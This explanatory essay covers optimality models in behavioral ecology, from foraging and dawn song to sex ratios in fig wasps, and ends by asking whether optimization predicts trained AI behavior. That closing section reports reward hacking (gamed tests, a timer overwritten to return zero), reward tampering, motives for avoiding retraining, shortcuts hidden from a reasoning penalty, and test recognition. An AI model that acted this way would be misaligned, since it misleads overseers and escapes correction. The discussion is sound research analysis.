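A bird that needs two items should therefore start in cover and go into the open only if it is unlucky. Its chance of survival would be 81 percent if it always fed in the open and 50 percent if it always fed in cover. A biologist who recorded only hunger would see equally hungry birds making different choices, because the best choice also depends on the time left.

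A computer can solve much larger problems in the same way. *Patch Selection Model*, a short program based on Clark and Mangel's 1999 textbook, handles reserves of up to 30 units over 20 periods.

### Hunger and danger

McNamara and colleagues used the method to ask when a vole should leave cover for food while a hawk is about. It should go if the food would raise its expected number of young by more than the risk of being caught would lower it. Food usually adds less for a vole with large reserves, which also has more future young to lose. The model therefore predicts a critical level of reserves below which the vole should leave cover.

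Experiments on many species broadly support this. Moran, Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues combined 126 studies in which researchers had changed animals' diets (*Poor condition promotes high-risk behaviours but context-dependency is key*). Most of the studies measured responses to predators or unfamiliar surroundings, not to variable food. Animals in poor condition took about 26 percent more risk on average (95 percent confidence interval 15 to 38 percent). The effect was strongest when animals had to feed near a predator or signs of one; in those tests, animals in poor condition took about twice as much risk.

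Moran and colleagues stated their hypotheses in advance and did not expect a clear overall effect. A well-fed animal has more to lose but may also be better at escaping, so state-dependent theory can predict that it will take either fewer risks or more. The true average may be smaller than 26 percent, because the effect was about 10 percent, and not clearly different from zero, in studies whose results the researchers had to request from the original authors.

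### Fat birds and dawn song

Fat protects a small bird from starvation, yet many birds carry less of it than they could. Dynamic models explain this by assuming that extra weight makes a bird easier for predators to catch. They predict that birds should carry more fat when food is unpredictable and less when predators are common.

Jan Ekman and Mikael Hake reported in 1990 that captive greenfinches increased their reserves when their food supply became unpredictable. In 1995 Andrew Gosler, Jeremy Greenwood and Christopher Perrins reported that great tits in England were heavier when sparrowhawks were absent and became lighter as the hawks returned. The match is striking, but the study was observational, so something else that changed over the same decades could have affected the birds' weight.

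*Ways to test stochastic dynamic programming models empirically* (Hutchinson and McNamara, 2000) describes a related model of the time of day at which birds sing. In each short period of the day, a male either looks for food or sings to attract a mate. The best policy is to sing when his reserves are above a certain level, the switchpoint, and to feed when they are below it. The switchpoint is low in the morning, because carrying fat all day is dangerous, and rises in the afternoon as the male prepares for the night.

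A male songbird can't know how cold the night will be, so he stores enough energy for a night almost as cold as any he might face. Most nights are milder, so he usually has energy left at dawn that he can use to sing. The model thus explains the dawn chorus as a by-product of storing energy for cold nights, and it also predicts a second peak of song at dusk.

Biologists already knew about both peaks, and the model produces them only with some values for the food supply. With other values, the simulated birds sing little at dawn and more as the day goes on. By Maynard Smith's rule, the model therefore has to predict something else as well. *Two tests of a stochastic dynamic programming model of daily singing routines* reports that wild European robins behaved as the model predicted in both tests.

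A dynamic model predicts that a young salmon with little fat will feed more in early winter than in late winter, because its reserves have to last longer. Hutchinson and McNamara cite a 1996 experiment that confirmed this prediction. A model in which only current fat mattered would have predicted no difference.

### More realism, more numbers

The energy budget rule requires three numbers, which are the bird's needs and the mean and standard deviation of its reserves. The version of the song model that Hutchinson and McNamara illustrate requires 20, including several for how the danger of singing and feeding rises with weight. Some of these are very hard to measure. Predators seldom attack while a biologist is watching, and a bird that senses danger may change its behavior, so the biologist can't observe how dangerous its usual behavior would have been.

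Even one extra number can change a model's prediction completely. Suppose that an animal needs 10 units of food to survive and 14 to survive and also breed at once. Using the values in an example by Houston and Rosenström, let survival alone be worth 5 and survival with immediate breeding 7. The animal can choose among three options with a mean of 12 units:

| Option | Possible amounts | Average value |
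|---|---|---|
| Constant | 12 | 5 |
| Moderately variable | 10 or 14 | 6 |
| Highly variable | 8 or 16 | 3.5 |

The moderately variable option is now the best, which could not happen with only the survival threshold. Rufous hummingbirds prefer intermediate variation in some experiments, and Andrew Hurly used two thresholds to explain this in 2003. But a modeler can make any of the three options the best by moving the thresholds, so this explanation needs a separate test.

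Hutchinson and McNamara recommend varying the uncertain parameters and testing only the predictions that hold throughout. For most dynamic models, these predictions are qualitative. Qualitative predictions are easier to satisfy by luck, so a modeler should test several of them. The successes with greenfinches, robins and salmon all involve qualitative predictions, so they support the direction of the predicted effects but not their size.

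A model can also leave out an important part of the animal's state. In some winters, Soay sheep that had bred were more likely to survive than sheep of the same age and weight that had not bred. Breeding is unlikely to help a sheep survive the winter, so the sheep that bred were probably in better condition in some way that their age and weight did not reflect.

A biologist could test the song model for such a gap by putting a small balance under a robin's song post and recording the bird's weight whenever it sings or leaves to feed. The lowest weight at which it sings should rise through the afternoon. If that weight varies widely from day to day at the same hour, the robin is probably responding to something else as well, such as a neighbor's song or the coming night's temperature.

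## Sex ratios: the closest quantitative fit

The best-known model of the sex ratio (the share of sons among a mother's offspring) requires little more than the number of mothers that lay eggs in the same place, whereas the model of robin song required 20 numbers, several of them hard to measure. Research on sex ratios has produced many of the best tests of evolutionary theory, according to *The quantitative genetic basis of sex ratio variation in Nasonia vitripennis*.

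### Why most species have equal numbers of sons and daughters

The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher gave the standard explanation in 1930. It depends on the principle that members of the rarer sex tend to have higher fitness. Seger and Stubblefield, in *Models of sex ratio evolution*, credit this principle to several authors, including Darwin.

Every animal has one father and one mother, so the males of a generation have exactly as many offspring in total as the females. If 100 males and 200 females produce 400 young, the average male has four and the average female two. A parent that has only sons then gets twice as many grandchildren as one that has only daughters. Alleles that lead parents to have more sons therefore spread until the sexes are equally common. If males are the more common sex, alleles that lead parents to have more daughters spread instead.

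Fisher's argument predicts that parents across a population will put equal total effort into sons and daughters. If a son takes twice as much food to raise as a daughter, there should be two daughters for every son.

The prediction doesn't depend on how many males breed. William Hamilton (1967) reported in *Extraordinary Sex Ratios* that in some bark beetles, one male attracts up to eight females and many males go unmated. Half of the young are still male, because the successful males have enough offspring to make up for those that never mate.

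### When brothers compete with one another

Fisher assumed that a male competes for mates with all the other males in the population. Hamilton pointed out that in many small insects and mites, males compete mainly with their brothers, which biologists call local mate competition. In his model, n mated females lay equal numbers of eggs on an isolated food source, such as a fly pupa. The offspring mate there at random, and the mated daughters then leave to find new food sources.

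A mother who lays her eggs alone gains nothing from having more sons than it takes to mate with all her daughters, since extra sons only take matings from their brothers. An extra daughter can leave to lay eggs and is also another mate for the sons.

Suppose that one mother has a share x of sons, while the other n − 1 mothers have a share r. Her fitness is proportional to the number of her daughters plus the number of females that her sons mate with:

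W = (1 − x) + [x / (x + (n − 1)r)] × [(1 − x) + (n − 1)(1 − r)].

The first bracket is her sons' share of the matings, and the second is the number of females available. If r is an ESS, no other x gives a higher W, so the slope of W is zero at x = r:

−1 − 1/n + (n − 1)(1 − r)/(nr) = 0.

The first term is the daughter she gives up by having a son instead. The second is the loss to her sons of a possible mate, and the third is the additional matings that another son brings. Solving for r gives

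r = (n − 1) / (2n).

The best share of sons is therefore 0.25 for two mothers and 0.4 for five, and it approaches Fisher's 0.5 as the number of mothers grows. For one mother it is zero, which in practice means just enough sons to mate with all her daughters.

The table shows the case of two mothers with 100 eggs each, when the other mother has 25 sons.

| Sons | Daughters | Females her sons mate with | Total |
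|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 47 | 137 |
| 25 | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| 50 | 50 | 83 | 133 |

With 50 sons, she would do better than her neighbor, whose total would fall to 117. But she would do worse than with 25 sons, and selection depends on how she does relative to mothers everywhere, not just her neighbor. If both mothers had almost no sons, each could get nearly 200, but either could then gain by having a few more sons.

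### A correction for wasp genetics

When Hamilton simulated two mothers with wasp genetics, the best share of sons was between 0.205 and 0.215 instead of 0.25, and he did not know why.

A wasp's fertilized eggs become daughters, which have two copies of each gene, and her unfertilized eggs become sons, which have one. Sons get all their genes from their mother whether or not she mated with a relative. But if she mated with her brother, her daughters also inherit some of her family's alleles from their father. Inbreeding therefore makes a mother more closely related to her daughters but not to her sons.

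Taylor and Bulmer (1980), in *Local Mate Competition and the Sex Ratio*, worked out the exact prediction for wasps:

r = (n − 1)(2n − 1) / (n(4n − 1)).

The formula gives 3/14, or about 0.214, for two mothers, which agrees with the simulation, and 0.38 for five. It equals Hamilton's formula multiplied by (1 + F)/(1 + 2F), where F is the inbreeding coefficient, the chance that an individual's two copies of a gene come from the same recent ancestor. If there are always two mothers, F is 0.2. By the formula in *Female biased sex ratios under local mate competition* (1993), this level of inbreeding raises a mother's relatedness to her daughters from 0.5 to 0.67, while her relatedness to her sons remains 1.

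The prediction also depends on which genes control the sex ratio:

| Genes in control | Best share of sons | With two mothers |
|---|---|---|
| Mother's, ordinary inheritance | (n − 1)/(2n) | 0.25 |
| Mother's, wasp inheritance | (n − 1)(2n − 1)/(n(4n − 1)) | 0.21 |
| Father's, wasp inheritance | (n − 1)/(n(4n − 1)) | 0.07 |
| Father's Y chromosome | (n − 1)/n | 0.50 |

A modeler who makes the phenotypic gambit can therefore get the wrong number even in the method's best case. A gene on the Y chromosome can shift the ratio so far that the population dies out. Hamilton calculated that this could happen in about 15 generations if mating is random, females have two offspring each, and one male in 1,000 initially carries a Y chromosome that gives its carriers only sons. For wasps, however, modelers need to know only how the species inherits its genes and that the mother controls fertilization,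 not which particular genes are involved.

### Wasps that share a host

Hamilton's first evidence came from comparing species. In a bark beetle species that mates before dispersing, only 21 of 196 beetles were male. In a related species that disperses before mating, 26 of 58 were male. This fits the model, but the model also predicts that an individual female will adjust the sex ratio of her offspring to her circumstances.

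*Nasonia vitripennis*, a small wasp that lays its eggs on fly pupae, allows a test of that prediction. In experiments by H. G. Wylie, females had 20 percent sons when alone on a fresh host and 59 percent when other females were present and had already used the host. Hamilton could say only that the change was in the right direction, because his model predicts that a second wasp that lays as many eggs as the first will have at most 25 percent sons.

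John Werren allowed the two clutches to differ in size. If the second wasp lays only a few eggs, her sons will compete mostly with another female's sons and will have many unrelated mates, so she should produce more sons. For example, suppose that the first wasp lays 40 eggs, including four sons. Hamilton's fitness formula, adapted to unequal clutches and without the correction for wasp genetics, gives these values:

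| Eggs laid by second wasp | Best number of sons | Share of sons |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9 | 22% |
| 20 | 7 | 35% |
| 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 5 | 5 | 100% |

Werren reported in 1980 that the first wasps to lay eggs had about 9 percent sons and that, as predicted, the second had a larger share of sons when their clutches were relatively small. A simple rule may produce much of this pattern. Greeff and Kjellberg (2022) reported in *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems* that second females lay at least seven sons before any daughters, while first females begin with at least three daughters.

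The wasps do not respond to everything that matters in the model. A female that has mated with her brother should have fewer sons, because she is more closely related to her daughters. Shuker (2004) tested this with five females per patch, where the difference should be larger than in earlier experiments, and found no effect. The females apparently cannot recognize their relatives. West, Dall and colleagues explain in *Behavioural Ecology in the 21st Century* that *Nasonia* females can also misjudge how many others are using a patch, because they detect other females by their eggs. A female may also have many sons because she is short of sperm, as Holditch, Ochoa and colleagues (2022) found in *Sperm Limitation Produces Male Biased Offspring Sex Ratios in the Wasp*.

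### Fig wasps

Fig wasps seem especially well suited to testing Hamilton's model. One or a few mated females crawl into a fig, pollinate its flowers, lay their eggs and usually die there. Their offspring mate inside the fig before the daughters fly away. A biologist can open a fig shortly before the daughters leave, count the dead mothers and compare the numbers of sons and daughters.

Wang, Ridley and colleagues (2009) report in *Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps* that fig wasp broods are typically about 10 percent male with one mother, 25 percent with two and 40 percent with four. The figures for two and four mothers are close to the 25 and 37.5 percent given by Hamilton's original formula, but wasps require the corrected formula, which gives lower values.

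Edward Allen Herre adapted the correction to species in which the number of mothers varies from fig to fig. He estimated F from the typical number of mothers per fig in a species and n from the number in a particular fig. If F is 0.2, a female who shares a fig with one other should have 21 percent sons. If F is 0.6 because most figs in her species have only one mother, she should have 18 percent. Some studies, including Herre's from 1985, suggest that more inbred species do have fewer sons.

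*Optimality, plasticity and selective regime in fig wasp sex ratios* (Herre 1987) compared 13 species and found qualitative agreement with the theory. The fit was closest in the situations that each species met most often. This is expected, because selection against a mistake is weaker when few individuals are in a position to make it. If a mistake lowers fitness by 10 percent but only one mother in 20 is ever in a position to make it, it lowers average fitness by only 0.5 percent. Herre's result suggests that an optimality model is more likely to fail in situations that a species rarely meets.

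Greeff and Kjellberg later compared the corrected predictions with data from 25 species. In nearly all of them, the share of sons rose with the number of mothers, but on average it was 1.5 percentage points below the prediction with two mothers and 4.3 points below with three. With three mothers, it was below the prediction in 17 of 20 species.

Deaths before adulthood could account for some of this gap, because the model predicts the sex ratio of the eggs and biologists usually count adults. In one species, about 23 percent of males and less than 7 percent of females died while developing. If 21.4 percent of the eggs were male and the death rates were 23 and 7 percent, 18.4 percent of the adults would be male. That difference of 3 percentage points is twice the average gap for two mothers. But in another species more females than males die, so biologists would have to measure deaths in each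 species before using them to explain the gap.

### Sons first, daughters later

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps*, offered a simpler explanation of why the proportion of sons rises when mothers share a fig. In five species, they killed some mothers after an hour of laying. Their broods were 66 to 70 percent male, compared with 14 to 21 percent for mothers that laid for their whole lives, so the wasps lay most of their sons first.

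A wasp can come close to the optimal sex ratio without noticing any other female. Suppose she always lays 20 sons and then only daughters. If she is alone and lays 180 eggs, 11 percent are sons. If a second wasp takes up half of the space and the first lays only 90 eggs, 22 percent are sons, almost exactly the corrected prediction when F is 0.2. With four wasps laying 45 eggs each, the share is 44 percent, which is too high.

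Experimenters can separate the two explanations by adding females that cannot produce young. In one species they cut off the companions' egg-laying organs, and in another they sterilized them with radiation. The fertile female laid more sons in both cases, so these wasps respond to the presence of other females. Greeff and Kjellberg conclude that about half of the species studied make such an adjustment in addition to laying sons first. They consider the evidence strong that selection favored mostly female broods, but not strong that it shaped a precise response to the number of mothers.

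### Differences between individuals

The biologist Steven Orzack objected that most fig wasp studies compare the model only with average sex ratios, which can hide differences between mothers. Fig wasp broods usually vary more in sex ratio than they would if every egg had the same chance of being male. In 1990 Orzack also reported inherited differences in sex ratio within a natural population of *Nasonia*. The model does not predict such differences, so for these wasps it fails the requirement in Orzack and Sober's test that a model fit every individual equally well.

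More recent work confirms that some of the variation is genetic. *Genomics of sex allocation in the parasitoid wasp Nasonia vitripennis* (Pannebakker, Cook and colleagues, 2020) compared 25 inbred laboratory lines and attributed about 11 percent of the variation in sex ratio to genetic differences. It also found signs that some of the same genes affect clutch size, so selection on one trait could move the other away from its optimum.

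Small differences of this kind have little effect on fitness. Greeff and Kjellberg calculated that if two fig wasps lay 210 eggs each and F is 0.2, the best number of sons is 45, but any number from 42 to 48 gives at least 99.9 percent of the maximum fitness. *Optimal sex allocation in a fig wasp* (Greeff and Newman, 2010) reports that females of one species took both their own and the other female's clutch size into account. Large clutches still had too few sons, but the typical loss of fitness was only about 1 percent.

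### Why the method works better here

In the wasps, the currency is very close to fitness, because a modeler counts daughters and matings and doesn't have to convert energy or danger into offspring. Sons and daughters develop from similar eggs, so a mother gives up about one daughter for each son. A closed fig largely determines who can mate with whom. The mother controls the sex of each egg by fertilizing it or not.

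Selection for the overall bias is also strong. A lone mother with 10 percent sons has 80 percent more daughters than one with 50 percent sons. In the earlier clutch size example, laying two eggs too many or too few changed the number of recruits by only 4 percent.

The evidence from birds and mammals is weaker. In 2004 John Ewen, Phillip Cassey and Anders Møller combined many studies of birds and found little evidence that mothers generally control the sex of their young. One striking exception is the Seychelles warbler. Jan Komdeur and colleagues reported in 1997 that pairs without helpers had 77 percent sons on poor territories and 13 percent on rich ones. Daughters often stay to help their parents, which benefits the family only if there is enough food.

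A bird or mammal cannot control the sex of its young by withholding sperm, because sex depends on which chromosomes the egg or sperm carries. The relative value of sons and daughters may also depend on the mother's rank, her food supply and later competition among relatives, which are all harder to measure than the number of wasps in a fig. Sex ratio theory has still been useful in bird conservation. According to West and colleagues, conservationists doubled the population growth rate of the kakapo, a rare flightless parrot, by adjusting the birds' extra food to account for its effect on sex ratios.

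West and colleagues call behavioral ecology the most successful application of game theory in the natural or social sciences, and argue that fifty years of results have justified leaving out genetics and mechanism at first and adding them when useful. The wasp research supports that approach, since Hamilton's simple model correctly predicted the main trend before Taylor and Bulmer corrected the numbers. But their list of quantitative successes also includes the great tit's clutch of eight or nine eggs, and biologists still disagree about why great tits lay that number.

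## Does assuming optimization predict trained AI systems?

Sex ratio models predict well partly because biologists know almost exactly what selection favors in a wasp. AI developers are in a similar position, because they choose the quantity that training increases. They can try to predict a trained system's behavior the way a behavioral ecologist predicts a wasp's, by working out which behavior would score best and ignoring how training produces it.

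### Training compared with selection

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them to improve a score, the training objective. A language model first learns to predict the next word of a text. If it gives the actual next word a probability of p, its loss is −ln p, which is 1.4 when p is 0.25 and 0.1 when p is 0.9. The training program calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then takes a small step that lowers the loss:

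new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

It repeats this for a huge number of texts. Developers usually then use reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely.

The parallel with evolution looks like this:

| Evolution | Training |
|---|---|
| Fitness | Training objective |
| Selection over generations | Repeated changes to the weights |
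| Genetic architecture | Network design and training procedure |
| Environment in which a species evolved | Training data and tasks |
| Evolutionary lag | Use in conditions unlike those of training |

Predicting a network's behavior from its objective alone, while ignoring its design and the course of its training, is much like the phenotypic gambit. Ignoring the rules the network has learned is closer to the behavioral gambit.

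The analogy has limits. A biologist has to guess an animal's currency, while a developer can read the objective in the training program. Developers can also rerun training with a different reward or different starting weights, but biologists cannot rerun the evolution of gannets. Gradient updates modify a single network instead of selecting among individuals. No alleles are passed on, so training has no equivalent of the sickle-cell problem, in which the best type cannot breed true. Pleiotropy does have a counterpart, because the same weights affect many behaviors, and an update that improves one can change another.

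*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out another difference. Language models first learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they acquire concepts such as honesty very early. These concepts may then shape the models' motives in a way that has no counterpart in natural selection.

### Artificial foragers

The most direct test uses the marginal value theorem. In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) trained 12 agents in a simulated world with two patches. The reward in a patch fell by about 1 percent with each step an agent spent there, and entering one patch restored the reward in the other. The distance between patches varied from 5 to 12 meters during training.

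The agents stayed about 9.6 steps longer for each additional meter between patches, as the theorem predicts. But like many animals, they left too late, by 15.8 steps on average.

The theorem assumes that a forager maximizes its average intake, but these agents were trained on a slightly different objective, which discounted rewards more the longer an agent had to wait for them. For example, if each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 0.5 percent, a reward at the end of a 58-step trip, about the average length, counts for 75 percent of its full value, which makes leaving less attractive. When Wispinski and colleagues recalculated the best departure times using each agent's discount rate, the average error fell to 0.9 steps and was not significant (P = 0.74).

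With only 12 agents, the true average error could still be several steps, but this is a good quantitative result. The researchers knew the discount rates because they had set them, whereas those studying overstaying mice had to infer the animals' beliefs from the stays they wanted to explain. Anyone who assumed the textbook currency would have concluded that the agents were poor optimizers. However, the test distances were within the training range, so the result does not show how well the objective predicts behavior in unfamiliar conditions.

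Network design can also matter. *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* compared three learning systems in a similar task with the same reward. Two were "model-free", meaning they learned which actions to take without learning to predict their results. The third also learned a model of its surroundings and used it to anticipate those results. The third system's departures were closer to the theorem's predictions, and the study attributes this to anticipation rather than to reward maximization alone.

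A forecaster who knew only the reward would have expected the same behavior from all three. But the difference might disappear with more training, if the model-free systems were at one of Hammerstein's temporary stops. Wispinski's agents were also model-free and came close to their discounted optimum, but they trained for about 120 million steps, compared with 1.5 million in the later study. The tasks and algorithms also differed, so only training the same systems for longer could show whether the difference is temporary.

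### Predicting errors from next-word prediction

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used the training objective to predict where language models would make mistakes. They compared this approach to adaptationist explanation in biology. One of their examples is Clark's nutcracker, a bird that stores thousands of seeds a year and has better spatial memory than a related jay that depends less on stored food. They also cited Gould and Lewontin's warning that adaptationist explanations can mislead.

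McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a system trained to predict text should favor probable text even in tasks where probability is irrelevant. One such task is decoding a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places in the alphabet. By Bayes' rule, a predictor should rank the possible answers by

P(coded text | answer) × P(answer).

Suppose the network assigns the coded text a probability 20 times higher given the correct sentence than given a wrong one, but the wrong sentence is 100 times more common in ordinary writing. The product is then 5 times higher for the wrong sentence. If the correct sentence were instead 100 times more common, the product would be 2,000 times higher for the correct sentence.

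The researchers tested GPT-4, then a leading model, and found large differences in accuracy:

| Task | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding the cipher | 51% (probable sentence) | 13% (improbable sentence) |
| Reversing a list of words | 97% (probable result) | 53% (improbable result) |
| Translating into Pig Latin | 42% (common version) | 23% (rare version) |

If GPT-4 were an optimal predictor, it would not have made these errors. Only one sentence fits the code, so it would have given every other sentence a probability of zero. McCoy and colleagues therefore also had to assume that the network had learned the cipher imperfectly. With that assumption, they could use the objective to predict the direction of its errors. They did not try to predict the size of the effect, and they claimed only that some cases are harder for language models than others, not that models can't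 solve the harder ones.

A year later, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason step by step. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47 percent for the least probable sentences to 92 percent for the most probable. On some tasks the effect was no longer visible in accuracy. For instance, o1 scored 100 percent when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9 percent when using the second letters, a much rarer task. But it produced far more text on the rarer task.

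These scores are for models from 2023 and 2024, and current models are much stronger. The follow-up is also a weaker test than the original study because the researchers had said beforehand that o1 might or might not show the old pattern, so either result would have fit their approach. They attributed o1's improvement to its reasoning training and its remaining errors to next-word prediction. A forecaster who can choose between two objectives has some of the freedom that critics of adjustable currencies complained about. A stronger test would specify how much each kind of training should affect the errors.

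### Language models in foraging tasks

Next-word prediction did not directly reward language models for foraging in a simulation. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) let models search a simulated world for energy, and their movements resembled area-restricted search, in which an animal searches more thoroughly near places where it has found food. But the models collected two to three times as much energy when the program described their surroundings with coordinates as when it drew a map in text characters. The food was just as available in both cases, so a forecast based only on the best way to collect it would have missed the difference. A modeler has to discover the effect of the format separately, as with the limits on a wasp's perception.

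Instructions can also change a model's apparent attitude to danger. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), people and copies of the language model Llama-3.3-70B chose how far forward to forage at the risk of capture. Llama was more cautious than people when it had no assigned personality, but when given one, it went further forward than people on average and was captured more often. This is not surprising, since half of the assigned personalities were risk-seeking, but it means that the same trained weights can depart from human behavior in opposite directions. A forecaster therefore needs to know the prompt as well as the training objective.

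Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested something closer to leaving a patch. They gave language models questions to answer with a search tool that sometimes stopped returning anything useful. A model had eight actions in all and could either search again or answer.

The models whose judgments the researchers recorded called a failing tool's results useless 97 to 100 percent of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven models went on to answer at most 7 percent of the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one of them unaided. When the researchers forced it to answer, it got 114 right. The smaller models succeeded 15 to 17 percent of the time when they answered at that point, and at most 7 percent of the time when they continued.

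The basic instructions did not mention the limit of eight actions or that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so continuing to search could have been reasonable. Zhang and colleagues therefore told the models both facts. The smaller models then mostly answered on their last action. When the researchers doubled the limit, those models moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth but succeeded no more often.

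The models needed a rule connecting their judgments to their actions. When the surrounding program forced an answer after five useless results, Haiku's success rate across all test conditions rose from 50 to 60 percent. This is strong evidence against predicting these models' behavior by assuming that they maximize their chance of success on the task. It is weaker evidence about their training objectives, because training may never have penalized useless searches. Claude Sonnet 5 decided when to stop partly based on the evidence, without any prompting, so the problem may become less common in stronger models.

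### Whether reward becomes the goal

A system can earn a high reward without trying to earn it. Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning would usually produce such systems. If training rewards a robot for putting trash in a can, it strengthens the computations that led to the reward, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it, but the robot may never represent the reward itself.

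Many researchers expected trained AI systems to seek reward because training selects for reward. Turner replied that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal object in every training task is also the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for getting reward. Similarly, evolution selected animals for fitness without making them aim to maximize it.

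Behavioral ecologists can accept all of this, because Hamilton's model can predict a fig wasp's sex ratio even if she doesn't want grandchildren. The distinction starts to matter when reward no longer occurs with the things that usually accompany it, as when the red object is no longer the goal.

Turner's second point does limit predictions from the objective, even during training. Proofs that reinforcement learning finds the best policy require the system to explore thoroughly. In practice, the system tries only some of the possible actions, and training cannot reinforce an action it never tries. Similarly, natural selection cannot spread a useful allele that a population lacks.

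Turner later said that the essay was about model-free methods. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern Branwen objected that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The objection is strongest for systems that plan by searching for actions with high predicted reward.

By 2025, language models often "reward hacked", for example by writing code that produced the answers a test expected without solving the problem. In *2025 era reward hacking*, Turner argued that this did not refute the earlier essay, because a model that games a test is still completing the task as specified. A true reward optimizer would choose reward over completing the task if it could not have both, and might tamper with the reward itself. When Anthropic encouraged such tampering in an experiment, Claude changed its own reward function in only 8 of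 33,000 trials.

Turner also admitted being wrong to assume, in the 2022 essay, that a system would learn about reward too late for reward seeking to become its main goal. Language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training could reinforce reward seeking from the start. Turner now considers reward seeking more likely, but still doesn't think ordinary training will produce it by itself.

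Some readers thought the distinction made little practical difference. One suggested that models such as OpenAI's o3 already try to "solve the task" in ways that training never specifically rewarded, and that the task they pursue is closer to the reward than to what people intended. That would be enough to predict cheating on tests. Whether a model would also tamper with its reward is a separate question, on which the Anthropic experiment supports Turner for the model it tested.

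### Different motives, same training behavior

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) tried to bring these hypotheses into one framework in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They define a cognitive pattern as a computation that influences a system's actions, and they expect patterns to gain influence if they cause behavior that training reinforces. They define a motivation as a pattern that favors actions expected to lead to a particular outcome. The term describes the system's behavior and does not imply humanlike desires.

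Their example is a coding agent whose reward depends on passing tests and on a score from another model. Suppose that one of the tests is faulty, so that only incorrect code can pass it. Developers later offer the agent a high reward for doing something harmful, to see whether it will accept. The table applies their reasoning to a competent agent with each motivation:

| What the agent seeks | Faulty test in training | Developers' offer |
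|---|---|---|
| Reward | Passes it | Accepts |
| Influence after release | Passes it | Declines, to avoid retraining |
| A long-term goal that requires power | Passes it | Declines, to avoid retraining |
| Several narrow goals, such as passing tests | Passes it | Depends on the goals |
| What the developers intended | Fails it | Declines |

The first four motivations can all earn the maximum reward, so we cannot tell them apart from the objective alone. A suitable experiment could resolve the similar problem with the honeybees' two currencies, but some of these motivations also lead to the same choice in the developers' test. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) stresses that motives that produce identical behavior in training could lead to radically different behavior after release.

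Mallen and Shlegeris do not expect training to find the optimum. They write that current models "hardly behave optimally" in terms of reward, partly because many ways of cheating never came up during training. They therefore consider other influences alongside reward, including what the model learned from human text and a possible advantage for simpler or faster computations. They use the objective to narrow the range of likely motives without making the full phenotypic gambit.

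They also describe when their approach would fail. An agent that gets caught cheating early in training might never try subtler cheating that would have gone unnoticed. Its final behavior would then depend on the order of events, which their model leaves out. Developers also test systems and change the training when they dislike the results, which is another kind of selection. The 2026 follow-up adds that reflection or cultural exchange among AI systems might eventually affect their motives more than training does.

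The framework's flexibility is also a weakness. Its authors note that it can describe any behavior as a collection of motivations, each applying in one context, much as a biologist can always invent a currency that an animal's behavior maximizes. A forecaster can use the framework to predict behavior only by naming the motivations in advance.

### Cheating and flawed rewards

If cheating can earn reward, a simple optimization forecast is that trained systems will cheat whenever they can get away with it. A reader of *2025 era reward hacking* described a case that fits this forecast, in which an AI system was told to minimize the time a function took to run and overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. A forecaster who expected the system to minimize the measured time, rather than write the faster code the user wanted, could have predicted this. However, the goal came from an instruction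 and not necessarily from training, and a single case does not show how often systems cheat.

Cheating can also depend on the setting. Mallen and Shlegeris cite work by Anthropic researchers on a model that tried to game its reward in coding tasks but behaved well in conversation. That pattern fits a model with several narrow goals better than one with a single goal of earning reward.

Neither case shows how closely cheating follows the training objective. To find out, a company could train several copies of one model with rewards that differed only in how reliably they penalized cheating, then check whether more reliable penalties led to less cheating.

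A penalty can also have a different effect from the one its designers want. Suppose that a successful shortcut earns a model 1 unit of reward, and that mentioning the shortcut in its written reasoning triggers a penalty of 0.5:

- no shortcut: 0
- a shortcut that the model mentions: 1 − 0.5 = 0.5
- a shortcut that it does not mention: 1

The developers want the first outcome, but this reward favors the third. A forecaster who looks at how the program applies the penalty will expect the model not to mention its shortcuts, while one who relies on the developers' intentions will expect fewer shortcuts. Training can reach the third outcome only if the model sometimes takes a shortcut without mentioning it, so the forecast also depends on what the model tries during training.

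Mallen and Shlegeris raise a similar concern about safety tests. If developers repeatedly train a model against close substitutes for their tests, it may learn to behave well specifically in tests, or to recognize when it is being tested. They think this happened to some extent with Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

### What the animal record suggests

None of these results shows that training resembles evolution closely enough for findings about animals to apply to AI systems. The animal findings can only suggest hypotheses to test in experiments on those systems.

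Herre's fig wasps matched the predicted sex ratios best in the situations their species met most often. Training may similarly bring behavior closest to the optimum in common situations, since a mistake that matters in one training task out of 10,000 hardly affects the average reward. McCoy and colleagues' finding that models did worse on rare tasks fits this idea. But they explained it by the fact that a network learns more from more examples, which doesn't depend on the analogy with wasps.

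Researchers could test the hypothesis by training artificial foragers with a known reward and varying how often each distance between patches occurs. One distance might appear in half of the training episodes and another in one of every 1,000. Before training, they would calculate the best departure time for each of these distances, taking the discount rate into account, and how much reward an agent would lose by leaving ten steps late. They would then train several copies of two network designs.

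If rarity is the main problem, both designs should make larger errors at the rare distance, and those errors should shrink when that distance becomes more common, even if total training stays the same. If network design matters more, the two designs should differ even at the common distance. The researchers could then continue training to see whether that difference disappears. Nobody can run the same test on a wasp species that has stopped short of its optimum.
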